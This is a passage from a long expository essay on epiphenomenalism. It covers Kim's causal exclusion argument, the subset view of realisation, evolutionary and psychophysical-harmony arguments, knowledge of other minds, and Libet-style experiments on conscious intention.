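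Kim usually responds by splitting the property. He suggests that if Martians had a very different physiology, we should not expect a law about human pain to apply to them, and we should treat human pain and Martian pain as two properties. Block thinks Kim needs to justify splitting rigidity in the same way. Block also imagines an exact mirror image of a human brain. Its molecules would be chemically different from ours, and a pill that affected our brains might do nothing to it, but its internal workings would follow the same neural laws. It seems arbitrary to say that the two brains share no neural properties.

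A defender of Kim could say that diamond and glass share a more general structural property, in that their parts stay at fixed distances from one another. This would answer the example without splitting rigidity into a separate property for each material. The same reply would not help with pain unless we could say what structure all pains share and why anything with that structure hurts.

### The subset view

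The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker proposed a way for mental properties to have effects without being identical to physical ones. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Physical Realization* explains his account, called the subset view. Shoemaker thinks each property has a set of causal powers. A physical property realises a mental one if its powers include all the powers of the mental one.

Someone who believes that it is raining, wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas keep off rain will take an umbrella. The brain state that realises her belief that it is raining has the power to produce this behaviour. It also has powers unrelated to rain, such as the power to produce a particular pattern on a scan. A different brain state might realise the same belief in someone else. It would share the powers that matter to taking umbrellas but would look different on a scan. The belief has only the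 powers that the brain states realising it share.

On this view, the belief and the brain state do not compete to cause her to pick up the umbrella, because the belief's powers are part of the brain state's. Similarly, a committee's vote for a proposal does not compete with the votes of its majority. The belief also explains her action better, because the brain state's other powers made no difference to what she did.

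Piccinini asked Kim by email what was wrong with the subset view, and published part of the answer in *Kim vs. the Subset View of Higher Level Properties*. Kim thought the view was an attempt to solve a real problem by definition. To show that a brain state realises a belief in Shoemaker's sense, we have to show that the belief's powers include some of the brain state's powers to cause physical events. But the original question was whether the belief has any such powers. A reader, Alex Skiles, commented that this was a little unfair, because Shoemaker's followers are trying to show only that if mental properties have effects, the completeness of physics is no threat to those effects.

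Skiles seems right about the purpose of the view, but Kim's complaint matters for experience. A belief about rain that had no tendency to affect what someone does would hardly be a belief about rain, but we do not have the same reason to think that the hurt of a pain must have causal powers.

The review shows that Shoemaker's definition of realisation even allows for epiphenomenal qualia. Suppose a law of nature makes a brain state produce a feeling that has no effects. The feeling's set of powers is then empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the brain state counts as realising the feeling, even though this is the relation epiphenomenalists believe in. *The Subset View of Realization* excludes this case by requiring a non-empty set of powers. But the reviewer adds that a dualist could still satisfy the definition by giving feelings some of the brain state's powers, as redundant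 causes.

The umbrella example also has a problem. The brain state that realises the belief in one person causes her to take an umbrella only in combination with the brain states that realise her other beliefs and desires. A creature with a very different brain would need a different combination. The belief can take part in both combinations, but neither brain state would work in the other's. Each brain state therefore lacks one of the belief's powers, so by Shoemaker's definition neither realises the belief. The reviewer concludes that the definition needs revising.

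### Can equations settle it?

Ohmura and colleagues at the University of Tokyo have tried to define mathematically when a higher-level state is an epiphenomenon. In their definition, one rule determines the next physical state from the present physical state, and another determines the present higher-level state from that same physical state. If these two rules describe the whole system, the higher-level state is an epiphenomenon, because nothing that happens later depends on it separately from the physical state.

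They also prove that mentioning the higher-level state in the rule for the physical state does not help. For example, a heater might come on whenever the temperature of a room falls below 20 °C. We could write a rule that makes the molecules' next state depend partly on the temperature. But the molecules' present state determines the temperature, so we could replace "the temperature" with a very long description of the molecules, and the rule would then mention only molecules.

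By this definition, temperature is an epiphenomenon. Ohmura and colleagues accept that living things contain mechanisms that respond to temperature and acidity, but say that such quantities have no autonomy and so do not affect the debate. Their definition therefore covers anything we could leave out of a complete physical description, including many things that have effects.

To avoid epiphenomenalism, they add something to the higher level that the lower level does not determine. Suppose that a brain contains two neural networks, each of which transforms an input into an output. The higher level might require that the result be the same whichever network goes first. A list specifies which networks to combine and in what order. In words, the model has three rules:

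- The error is the difference between the two results. It depends on the networks and on the list.
- The next state of the neurons and their connections depends on their present state and on the error, and the system adjusts them to make the error smaller.
- The next list depends on the present list and on the state of a separate circuit, but not on the neurons in the two networks.

A change in the list can therefore change what the neurons do next, even though the neurons' own state did not cause the list to change. If the list never changes, the higher level becomes an epiphenomenon again.

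Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, propose this kind of feedback as a necessary condition for consciousness. They accept that something physical has to store the list and that the complete system obeys ordinary physical laws. But then the proposal doesn't seem to avoid epiphenomenalism. If we count the circuit that stores the list as part of the physical state, the whole system's next state depends only on its present physical state, and we can leave out the list just as we left out the temperature.

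They reply that physical laws describe how states change but do not distinguish causes from effects. The equation *a* = *f*/*m* relates force, mass and acceleration. We can change an acceleration by changing the force, but usually not the other way round, and the equation does not represent this difference. They think we need a separate causal description, in which the list can be a cause. This may be right, but their equations presuppose this view of causation and do not prove it. Someone who shares Kim's view of causes will say that the circuit storing the list produces the change.

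They also say that Kim's argument does not apply to their model, because he considers a single higher-level state and their model has many. However, M could stand for all of those states together. In any case, their model concerns the functions of consciousness, and they take no position on felt qualities in themselves.

### Accepting the conclusion

Most philosophers who discuss Kim's argument try to avoid epiphenomenalism, but Khan (2023) accepts it in *Epiphenomenalism from the Causal Exclusion Problem*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York. Khan thinks that all causal powers belong to the fundamental fields and particles of physics, and that the properties economists and biologists describe are those physical properties under other names. We should stop believing in any further property that appears to have no causal power, except experience, because we are certain that experience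 exists.

Khan explains the exception by distinguishing what a thing is like in itself from what it tends to do. A ball's roundness is part of what the ball is like in itself, and it is also why the ball rolls. Following John Heil, Khan holds that the roundness and the tendency to roll are one property, and that the same is true of everything physicists describe. Heil thinks it is also true of qualia and that they therefore have effects, but Khan thinks qualia are part of what a brain is like in itself and give it no tendency to do anything.

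Epiphenomenalists usually hold that an earlier brain state causes the experience. Khan instead thinks that the experience is an aspect of the brain state that occurs at the same time. On this view, pain makes a difference to the present, since a brain in pain differs from one that feels nothing, but it doesn't affect what happens next. Khan calls this dual-aspect epiphenomenalism.

Khan can still make sense of everyday explanations. A woman may say she chose a fruity perfume over a musky one because it smelt better. The brain state that went with the pleasant smell did lead to her choice, so her explanation identifies the right cause by how it feels. But Khan accepts that a silicon duplicate without experience would also talk about the colour purple and wonder how red could look the way it does. A person differs from the duplicate in that she directly apprehends her experience. Like acquaintance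 in Chalmers's account, this apprehension plays no part in producing what she says.

The main difficulty is to justify treating qualia differently from roundness. Khan's reason is that a scientist could list all the physical properties of a brain and still leave out what it is like to have it. Dualists give the same reason for thinking experience is something additional. Kim's argument alone would not have led Khan to treat experience as an exception.

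### No extra work and no effects

Shapiro and Sober (2007), as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, use an example about mice to show what is wrong with a common philosophical argument, that if a physical property P does all the causing, there is nothing left for a mental property M to cause. The length of a mouse's tail correlates with the length of its parents' tails. But cutting off the parents' tails doesn't change their genes or shorten their offspring's tails. So the parents' genes, not their tails, cause the length of the offspring's tails.

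Nobody can remove a belief and keep the brain state that realises it, so it makes no sense to ask what the belief contributes beyond what the brain state does. The same is true of temperature. The atoms of a hot stove account for the whole burn on someone's hand, so the stove's temperature adds nothing further, but this doesn't mean that the temperature has no effects.

Epiphenomenalists claim much more about experience. They think that if the psychophysical laws had been different, the brain state could have occurred without the pain, and the hand would still have moved. For them, pain is like the parents' tails in that the effect would occur without it, although nobody can actually remove the pain and leave the brain state in place.

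Shapiro and Sober think their point also applies to felt qualities, provided these are identical to neural properties. But nobody can explain why a particular brain state must hurt, whereas physicists can explain why atoms that move in a certain way must be hot. The encyclopedia adds that removing an objection to the view that pain has effects does not give us a reason to believe it.

Even if Block is right to reject step 6, the dualist argument survives. The strangling and the movements of Cain's molecules are not two separate causes of Abel's death, so we do not have to choose between them. But if pain is something that a further law of nature adds to the brain, then the pain and the brain state are separate, and it would be a strange coincidence if both were always enough to move the hand.

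## Do evolution and other people's behaviour count against it?

Epiphenomenalism may fit badly with what we know about living things, even if no argument about causes refutes it. Animals that feel pain and pleasure evolved from ancestors that presumably felt nothing, and their feelings suit their lives well. We also judge what other people feel from how they behave, which is puzzling if feelings don't cause behaviour.

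### Can something useless evolve?

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a simple argument from evolution in 1978, which Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, reconstructs like this:

1. Experience evolved.
2. If epiphenomenalism is true, experience is useless.
3. Useless features do not evolve.
4. Therefore, epiphenomenalism is false.

Premise 3 is false because a useless feature can evolve as a by-product of a useful one. Jackson's example is the polar bear, whose thick coat is heavy and slows it down. Natural selection favoured the coat because it is warm, and the weight came with it. An epiphenomenalist can say that selection favoured certain kinds of brain activity because they helped animals find food and escape danger, and that experience came with this activity.

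The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we understand why a warm coat has to be heavy, but have little idea why a capable brain has to come with a mind. If a company says it ignores religion when hiring, and all its employees turn out to share one religion, we want an explanation. Epiphenomenalists can answer that the psychophysical laws rule out equally capable brains without minds, so selection never had any to choose. That is like discovering that everyone qualified for the job shares the religion, which explains the hiring but leaves us wondering why all the qualified people share it. The objection is fair, but it is the old complaint that dualists leave the link between brain and mind unexplained, and evolution adds little to it.

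James looked for better evidence in the moments when we are most conscious. We barely notice our habitual actions, but we become intensely conscious when we hesitate, as before a dangerous leap. He thought that slight influences could tip a large brain either way, so its actions would be like throws of dice unless something biased them. He suggested that consciousness biases them towards what the animal needs.

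But a hesitating brain, unlike one following a habit, is weighing several actions against one another, and an epiphenomenalist can say that this kind of activity produces more intense experience. It is also hard to say what experience would add. *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* (2015), whose title uses the biologist's word for an evolutionary by-product, points out that reasoning and learning both seem possible without experience.

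### Why do harmful things hurt?

James's stronger argument is about which feelings we have. Suffocation, burns and poison feel bad, while eating when hungry and resting when tired feel good. James noted that an animal that enjoyed suffocating enough to hold its head under water would die within four or five minutes. But if pleasure and pain did nothing, he could see no reason why burning should not be delightful and breathing agonising. He knew of exceptions, such as the pleasure of drunkenness, but thought them too unusual to matter. He quoted the physiologist Fick's remark that if rivers ran with alcohol, we would have evolved either to hate it or to drink it safely.

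Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, calls the argument "formidable", although he does not think it refutes epiphenomenalism. In outline, he sets it out as follows:

1. Beneficial things are mostly pleasant, and harmful things are mostly unpleasant.
2. If pleasantness and unpleasantness had no effects on behaviour, nothing would explain this match.
3. If they do affect behaviour, natural selection explains it.
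4. Therefore, the hypothesis that they have effects is better than the hypothesis that they have none.

Experience might be a by-product of useful brain processes, as a polar bear's heavy coat is a by-product of its having a warm one. That would help us understand why a burn feels like something, but not why it feels bad.

In *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness*, Zietsch (2024) lists thirteen situations that would have helped or harmed our ancestors, such as eating a rich meal or looking over a cliff edge. As a rough estimate, if each were equally likely to feel pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, the chance that all the helpful ones would feel pleasant and all the harmful ones unpleasant is (1/3)¹³, or 1 in 1,594,323.

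Zietsch calls this a crude illustration, and it probably overstates the luck by treating the thirteen feelings as independent. If one system in the brain handles rewards, another handles threats, and each produces its own kind of feeling, then only two feelings have to be right, and on the same assumption the chance is 1 in 9. Mørch claims only that a mismatch would be more probable than a match, which is still enough to make an explanation worth looking for.

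### Robinson's definition of pleasure

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robinson replies to James by distinguishing two kinds of brain event. When someone eats a ripe peach, events in the sensory system produce the taste, and events in the reward system make the person take another bite and look for peaches again. Both kinds of event affect behaviour, so natural selection can act on them and on how they work together. Animals whose reward systems responded to rotten meat would have left fewer descendants than animals whose reward systems responded to ripe fruit.

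Robinson then proposes that "pleasure" refers, in any possible world, to whatever these reward events produce in consciousness. If selection has connected reward events with useful things, then useful things are generally pleasant. He explains displeasure in the same way, using the events that make an animal stop or avoid something.

Zietsch objects that on Robinson's definition there is "no problem to solve", and he prefers to define sensations by how they feel. Suppose the psychophysical laws had been different, and reward events had produced the feeling we get from a burn. People would then eat peaches eagerly while feeling agony, and the agony would count as pleasure under Robinson's definition. James wanted to know why we are not in that situation. Robinson's definition does not explain this, just as defining "first prize" as whatever is in box 1 does not explain why box 1 contains a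 gold watch rather than a lump of coal.

A defender of Robinson might say that the story makes no sense, because agony is bad only insofar as we want it to stop. Some philosophers think a feeling is unpleasant because of our attitude towards it. Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett argue against this kind of answer in *Psychophysical Harmony*. If the attitude is itself something we feel, such as a felt dislike, we still have to explain why it goes with avoidance. If the attitude is just a tendency to behave in certain ways, then a torture victim's pain is bad only because of its links to behaviour, and a mind without a body could have exactly the same experience with nothing bad about it. Cutter and Crummett find this implausible. Epiphenomenalists have a particular reason to agree, since they think the hurt of a pain is distinct from anything the body does.

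Robinson's reply explains part of the match. If the reward system produces a pleasant feeling, selection explains why peaches, water and warmth all give us that feeling, but not why the reward system produces a pleasant feeling.

### Psychophysical harmony

Cutter and Crummett think James noticed one case of "psychophysical harmony", their term for the many ways in which experiences fit the brain, and one another, so well that it seems extremely lucky. Someone who cups their hands to catch a ball usually has an experience of something round. If the psychophysical laws had been different, the same movements might have gone with an experience of a triangle or random static.

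The fit between experience and speech matters especially to epiphenomenalists. Robinson says that a report of pain is reliable because one brain state causes both the pain and the report. Cutter and Crummett reply with two imaginary machines that make sounds and print words. The first always makes a crunching sound before it prints "HIGH" and a soft buzz before it prints "LOUD". A common cause inside the machine would explain this completely. The second makes a high sound before it prints "HIGH" and a loud one before it prints "LOUD". A common cause explains why these sounds and words go together, but not why the words correctly describe the sounds.

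Cutter and Crummett accept that this does not matter for words like "red", whose meaning depends partly on the speaker's own experience. But we also say that red looks more like orange than like green. If the laws linking brain states to experiences had shuffled our colour experiences, our brains would have produced the same sentence, and it would have been false. Judgements about whether pain is good or bad could go wrong in the same way, as Yetter-Chappell accepts.

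Robinson has argued that the evolutionary principles that make perception reliable also make reports of experience reliable. This is true of the brain's part in the process, since selection can ensure that people say "that hurts" only when their brains have registered damage. But selection cannot change the psychophysical laws, so it cannot ensure that the brain state causing those words comes with a feeling of pain.

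Cutter and Crummett conclude that harmony is evidence for God, and they illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers. If someone thinks atheism is ten times as probable as theism, and that harmony is 50 times as probable under theism as under atheism, they should come to think theism is five times as probable as atheism, since 1/10 × 50 = 5. The calculation is correct, but it is hard to see how anyone could estimate the 50, which depends on how probable each conceivable set of psychophysical laws is and on what a creator would want. The philosopher Adam Pautz finds harmony deeply troubling, but he asks why we should not infer a God who loves suffering, given how much of it there is.

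Epiphenomenalists who don't want to bring in God could propose a law that gives each brain state whichever experience best suits what that state does. Cutter and Crummett mention this option and point out that it is an odd law for a naturalist to accept, since it makes the experiences we have depend on what is reasonable.

Schmid, in *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, also asks why the laws match the states of the universe so that there is any experience at all. For example, a law might have linked pain to an arrangement of matter that never occurs. Nobody would then have felt pain, however well the law suited that arrangement.

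### Which rivals face the same question?

James assumed that if pleasure affects behaviour, it makes animals seek more of whatever caused it. The philosopher Joseph Corabi pointed out that interactionists are not entitled to assume this. The laws of nature might have made burns cause pleasure and pleasure cause withdrawal. Animals under those laws would pull back from hot stoves as quickly as we do, and natural selection would favour them just as much.

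Interactionists must assume a law by which pain causes avoidance, and natural selection can then explain why burns cause pain. Epiphenomenalists must assume a law by which the brain events that cause avoidance also cause pain, and selection can then explain why burns cause those brain events. Each theory leaves one convenient law unexplained, so the match between feelings and usefulness does not favour either.

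Identity theorists say that pain is the brain event that leads to avoidance. Robinson replies that nobody could have worked this out in advance, because as far as anyone could tell by reasoning, that brain event might have turned out to be pleasure. So the general claim that feelings are brain events does not lead us to expect pain to go with avoidance, and the fact that it does is not evidence for the claim. Identity theorists do have one advantage. If pain is that brain event, it could not have been any other, so it is not a matter of luck that eating peaches isn't painful. Dualists have to admit that it really could have been.

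Cutter and Crummett argue that Russellian monists face the question too, because matter could have had a different intrinsic nature under the same physics, and our experiences might then have been dull or chaotic. Functionalists who define pain by what it does avoid the question, since a state that did something different would not be pain. Illusionists also avoid it, because they think there are no felt qualities to match. Robinson defines pleasure in a way similar to the functionalists, but he still faces the question because he also believes in a felt quality distinct from anything the brain does.

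Mørch thinks her "phenomenal powers view" does explain the match. On this view, the way pain feels makes whoever has it try to avoid it, and nothing that felt that way could do otherwise. The doubly inverted laws are then impossible, and natural selection explains the rest. If this is right, James's argument works and epiphenomenalism is false. Cutter and Crummett accept that it is hard to imagine a pain that doesn't make the person who has it want to be rid of it. But trying to escape pain is useful to an animal only if the right movements follow, and they see no contradiction in a pain that puts out a candle on the other side of the world, or that moves particles in the brain in ways that don't help the person avoid it.

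Wright (2024) argues that Mørch's account also needs the claim that the self has certain causal powers, and that James's argument succeeds once we add this claim. Another paper by Wright, listed on PhilPeople, defends the evolutionary objection against Robinson and Corabi. Robinson's *List of Publications* includes a forthcoming reply.

Zietsch proposes instead that we learn the match as we grow up. Sensations that regularly accompany food or injury come to seem good or bad, while colours, which accompany neither reliably, stay mostly neutral. He says this account fits most theories of consciousness but not epiphenomenalism. An epiphenomenalist could give a similar account of the brain, in which sensory events become linked to reward events, but it would again depend on a law that makes reward events feel good.

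### How do we know that other people feel anything?

Suppose Ben hits his thumb with a hammer and shouts, and Anna concludes that he is in pain. John Stuart Mill and Bertrand Russell defended this kind of inference by analogy. On their reasoning, pain causes Anna's own shouts, so it probably causes Ben's too. An epiphenomenalist cannot argue this way, because epiphenomenalism holds that pain doesn't cause anyone to shout. Critics conclude that epiphenomenalists cannot know that other people have minds.

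Jackson and others have answered that Anna can reach the same conclusion through the brain:

1. Ben's shout is evidence that his brain is in a state like the one that makes Anna shout.
2. In Anna, that state also produces pain.
3. Similar causes usually have similar effects.
4. Therefore, Ben's brain state probably produces pain too.

Robinson thinks it is safer to infer similar effects from similar causes than similar causes from similar effects, because very different causes can have very similar effects. For example, an actor can shout just like someone with a crushed thumb. Anna may not even need to hear Ben shout to infer that he is in pain, since she saw the hammer land and knows that his body is built like hers.

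The argument relies on Anna's knowledge of her own pain, so it fails if the self-stultification objection succeeds. It also generalises from a single person, but so does the analogy that Mill and Russell used. If Anna knows that her brain state produces pain, it would be strange if the law of nature linking the two did not apply to Ben, whose brain is almost the same. She can infer from his shout which state his brain is in, but the shout is not evidence that any law links such states to pain, as the likelihood calculation for reports of pain shows.

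The argument gets weaker as the brains become less alike. Huxley inferred that dogs are conscious because they seem to dream, and a dog's brain is similar enough to ours to make this a good inference. Robinson argued in a 1997 paper that some nonhuman animals can have pains that matter morally. James thought that our consciousness must exceed an oyster's, but admitted that this would be hard to prove.

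An octopus is a harder case, because it behaves in complicated ways but has a nervous system very unlike ours, with most of its neurons in its arms. Suppose an octopus guards an injured arm and afterwards avoids the place where the injury happened. We can infer that some state of its nervous system does a similar job to the human brain state that goes with pain, but the two states are physically very different. Whether the octopus feels pain depends on whether the psychophysical law links pain to the job a state does or to its physical make-up.

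The octopus may feel nothing if the law links pain to a particular kind of neural circuit, but it is in pain if the law links pain to any state that does that job. Cases like Ben's cannot settle which law is true, because people have both the circuit and the state that does the job. The octopus's behaviour cannot settle it either, because epiphenomenalists expect the same behaviour under both laws. They can still appeal to simplicity, but it is not obvious which law is simpler.

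Identity theorists have much the same difficulty, since they have to decide whether pain is a kind of circuit or whatever state does pain's job. A functionalist who defines pain by its job would only need to find that state. If interactionists found an event in the octopus's nervous system with no sufficient physical cause, which is possible in principle, they would have evidence that something non-physical was at work, but not of how the octopus felt.

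Robinson's definition of pleasure and displeasure guarantees that any feeling the octopus has counts as unpleasant if it comes from the events that make the octopus avoid things. But the definition does not settle whether the octopus feels anything, or whether such a feeling would be at all like the pain of a crushed thumb.

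## Could an experiment show whether experience has effects?

Epiphenomenalists and their rivals make the same predictions about how an octopus will behave, so watching one cannot settle their dispute. Experiments on people might seem more promising, because psychologists can ask people what they feel and when. Since the 1980s, several laboratories have reported that the brain starts preparing a movement before the person feels any urge to make it. Some readers have concluded from these reports that conscious decisions have no effects.

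These experiments test whether a particular conscious decision came too late to cause a particular movement. Epiphenomenalists make the much broader claim that no experience ever has any physical effect. Even if an urge comes too late to move a finger, it could still cause the person to talk about it.

### Libet's clock

The best-known experiment is by the American neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet. *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) reports recordings of six college students, one of whom gave little usable data. Each student watched a spot of light circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. After the first full circle, the student flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it, without planning the moment. Then they reported where the spot had been when they first felt they wanted to move.

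Electrodes on the forearm showed when the muscle started to contract, and electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that can begin a second or more before a voluntary movement. A computer averaged the recordings from 40 movements at a time. When the students reported no planning, the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the average reported urge, and the gap was at least 150 milliseconds in every series. When they had planned some of the movements, the gap was about 800 milliseconds.

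To check whether the students were just bad at reading the clock, the researchers gave them faint pulses on the back of the hand at unpredictable times and asked when they felt them. The average error was about 50 milliseconds, too small to explain the gap. The researchers concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding to act. But Libet suggested that a person could still veto the movement after feeling the urge, so he did not think consciousness was powerless.

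The clock measures when an urge seems to have occurred, which may not be when it occurred. *Decoding time from space*, a review of the rotating-clock method, connects the experiment with Libet's earlier theory that we feel a touch about half a second late but experience it as happening at the moment of contact. If people can misdate a touch, they may misdate an urge too. Recent work also suggests that the result depends partly on what participants attend to. *Spatial Distance and Temporal Attentional Focus Modulate Voluntary Action Preparation and Awareness* reports that attention affects both preparation for a voluntary action and awareness of it. However, Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, found that moderate changes to bodily sensation had no effect.

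*The performance of mind* objects instead that the students had consciously decided to move before any readiness potential began, because they had agreed to take part and knew what to do. Only their awareness of the exact moment came late. This is a good reply to anyone who says that consciousness had no part in the movements, but an epiphenomenalist can still say that the brain state accompanying the students' agreement caused the movements.

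### Predictions several seconds ahead

Libet's gap was short, and the readiness potential did not show which of several actions a person was about to take. In 2008, Soon, Brass and colleagues tried to improve on both points in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*. Volunteers watched a letter that changed every half second while a scanner tracked blood oxygen in their brains. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed either a left or a right button, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They waited 21.6 seconds on average before pressing, and in 88.6% of cases they reported deciding within the last second before the press.

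The researchers trained a program to recognise the patterns of brain activity that came before each choice. Patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, carried information about the choice seven seconds before the volunteers said they had made it. Because blood flow responds slowly to neural activity, the researchers estimated that the neural activity came up to ten seconds before. Errors in reading the letters could not plausibly explain a gap that long.

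However, the predictions were only 55% to 60% accurate, according to *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, a review of this research. Guessing would give 50%. The early activity may have influenced the choice without determining it. *Free will debates* adds that people tend to assume this activity is the brain unconsciously making the decision, when it could be doing something else.

Researchers have made better predictions over shorter periods by recording from individual neurons. In one study of twelve people, the activity of 256 neurons in an area involved in planning movement was enough to predict an approaching decision with more than 80% accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the person was aware of it. These results still need interpretation, because activity that predicts a decision isn't necessarily the decision itself.

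### Does the readiness potential reflect a decision?

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that the early part of the readiness potential reflects random fluctuations. On their account, it arises like this:

1. A volunteer knows that they should move at some point soon. This brings activity in the brain's movement areas closer to the threshold at which a movement starts.
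2. The activity keeps rising and falling at random.
3. When it happens to cross the threshold, the volunteer moves.
4. Researchers line up the recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Every recording ends with activity reaching the threshold, so the average climbs towards it.

Similarly, someone who averaged charts of a share's price over the days before each record high would see a smooth climb, even if the price had moved at random.

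In the model, the level of activity *x* changes over a short time d*t* by

d*x* = (*I* − *kx*) d*t* + random noise

*I* is a steady push and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. The researchers used *I* = 0.11, *k* = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, the activity would settle where the push and the leak balance, at 0.11 / 0.5 = 0.22, which is below the threshold, so the volunteer would never move. Random noise usually shifts the level by about 0.1 in either direction, which is enough to carry it over the threshold eventually. The steady push ensures that a movement happens fairly soon, but its exact timing depends on chance.

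Schurger and colleagues chose these values to match how long volunteers waited before moving. Without further adjustment, the same values reproduced the shape of the readiness potential very closely. The account would also explain why crayfish show a similar build-up before they move.

The researchers also tested the prediction that, if the activity is always fluctuating, it should sometimes be near the threshold when nobody is about to move. They repeated Libet's experiment but sometimes interrupted the volunteers with a click, which told them to press the button at once. The volunteers could not know when a click was coming, but a slow change like the readiness potential preceded the clicks to which they responded fastest, and it was weaker before the clicks to which they responded slowly. This is what we would expect if the quick responses came when the activity already happened to be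 high.

On this account, the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, when the activity crosses the threshold. The volunteers reported feeling the urge 152 milliseconds before the movement on average, so Libet's gap disappears. Schurger and colleagues claimed only to have shown that this is possible.

*Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) provides further support. Students waited about three seconds, then pressed a key whenever they felt like it. If a tone sounded first, they had to hold back and say whether they had already been preparing to press. In the 20 students whose data the researchers analysed, the readiness potential before the tone did not differ between yes and no answers. By the researchers' measure, the data favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about 11 to 1. A clear readiness potential appeared when the tone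 came too late for the students to stop.

Earlier studies had found a link between the readiness potential and reports of preparing to move, and Gavenas and colleagues found one too when they mixed the unstoppable movements in with the others. They also simulated several explanations of the readiness potential, and the only one that fitted was random accumulation combined with the assumption that students answered by checking how the activity changed just after the tone. They found some evidence that the students' awareness of preparing was associated with a different signal, a weakening of a rhythm over the motor cortex.

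If the noise account is right, the early readiness potential is not an unconscious decision, so Libet did not show that the brain decides before the person feels the urge to move. But it would not follow that the urge causes the movement. An epiphenomenalist can say that the threshold crossing causes both, and that this is why they occur so close together.

### The feeling of being in control

Other psychologists have studied whether people can tell when they control what happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1999 study by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, and later work of the same kind, in which participants judged that they had partial control over movements they did not control at all. Some of these experiments used devices like ouija boards, where several people rest their fingers on a pointer and it is hard to tell who is moving it. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and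 Timothy Wilson found that people sometimes explain their judgements with reasons that had not influenced them.

These studies weaken the objection that epiphenomenalism is obviously absurd. If we can feel in control of a movement when we are not, then feeling in control does not prove that our conscious intentions move us. But these errors do not show that the feeling is usually wrong.

Critics also point out that real decisions are very different from those in the laboratory. Someone deciding whether to accept a job has reasons to weigh, but Libet's students had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. *Action fluency and conscious intention* notes that researchers have no agreed definition of a voluntary act, and lists four proposed features: the person is conscious of acting, the act is spontaneous, nothing external immediately triggers it, and it serves a goal or responds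 to reasons. The movements in Libet's task have the first three features but hardly the fourth, which matters most for the question of whether deliberation makes a difference.

More elaborate versions of these experiments could deal with many of the criticisms. They might show, for example, that conscious urges never cause finger movements, but this would still fall well short of establishing epiphenomenalism. All these researchers relied on participants' reports of their feelings. If the urge helped cause Libet's students to report it, the urge had a physical effect. If it did not, brain activity alone produced the report, and researchers who use the report to date the urge are relying on an untested link between report and urge.

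### Can anyone change a feeling without changing the brain?

To find out whether one thing causes another, experimenters change the first and hold fixed everything else that might affect the second. This is easy with Shapiro and Sober's mice, because cutting the parents' tails doesn't change the genes that affect the tails of both parents and offspring.

We would need a similar pair of scissors for experience. Suppose that volunteers keep a hand in iced water for as long as they can bear it, and that a painkiller lets them keep it there twice as long. Common sense says that they last longer because it hurts less. But the drug works by changing the brain, and the three main theories give different explanations of the same result:

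| Theory | What the drug does | Why the hand stays in longer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity theory | It changes the brain state that is the pain | There is less pain |
| Interactionism | It changes the brain, which then produces less pain | The weaker pain has less effect on the brain |
| Epiphenomenalism | It changes the brain, which then produces less pain | The brain has changed, and the weaker pain makes no difference |

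The same is true of hypnosis, distraction, surgery and electrical stimulation, since each changes the brain. The case of Huxley's sergeant raises a similar problem, because his injury certainly damaged his brain and may also have removed his experience.

To isolate the effect of the pain, an experimenter would have to suspend the psychophysical law that links pain to the brain state and see whether the volunteer still pulled their hand away, but nobody can suspend a law of nature.

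### Baumgartner and Woodward

Some philosophers, called interventionists, think causation should be understood in terms of such experiments. On their view, X causes Y if some way of changing X would also change Y. The change must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. For example, giving a mouse a drug that altered both its tail and its genes would not be a fair test of what its tail does.

Shapiro and Sober rely on a view of this kind when they say that mental properties can have effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Baumgartner objected in 2010 that this view does not allow them to say so. His reasoning is roughly as follows:

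1. A mental property causes behaviour only if someone could, at least in principle, change it without affecting the behaviour by another route.
2. A mental property depends on a brain state, so nobody can change the property without changing the brain state.
3. The brain state affects behaviour too.
4. Therefore, every change to the mental property also affects behaviour by another route, and no change is a fair test.

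James Woodward, a leading interventionist, replied in 2015 that, in essence, we should hold other causes fixed only when they are separate from the thing we are testing. A cook who turns up an oven to see whether the heat browns the bread also makes the molecules in the oven move faster. She doesn't need to hold their motion fixed, because that motion is what makes the oven hot.

This reply is sensible for temperature, and equally sensible for pain if a brain state makes up the pain in the same way. But epiphenomenalists say that the brain state produces the pain, as genes produce a tail. If so, the brain state is a separate cause, and a fair test would have to hold it fixed. The two sides disagree about whether pain is more like the oven's temperature or the mouse's tail, and until we know which it is, we cannot say whether the painkiller experiment tests the effects of pain.

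### What could count as evidence?

Even if no experiment can isolate experience, some discoveries would affect how plausible epiphenomenalism is. The main argument for it assumes causal closure, and physiologists could find that closure is false.

Suppose that quantum physics gives an event at the junction between two neurons a 50% chance of happening, and that pain raises the chance to 51%. In 10,000 trials with pain, we would expect 5,100 events instead of 5,000. Chance alone usually shifts the total by about 50, so an excess of 100 would not be very surprising. In 40,000 trials, we would expect 20,400 events instead of 20,000, while chance would usually shift the total by about 100. Chance alone would produce an excess of 400 only about once in 30,000 experiments of that size.

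It would be hard to know that the physical chance really was 50%. If researchers found an excess, they would first look for a physical influence they had missed, and in the past they have found one. But if a careful search failed, and the excess appeared only when people were in pain, interactionism would become much more plausible. Epiphenomenalists could still say that something other than pain was responsible, but they would have lost their main reason for denying that pain has effects.

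| Discovery | Epiphenomenalism | Identity theory | Interactionism |
|---|---|---|---|
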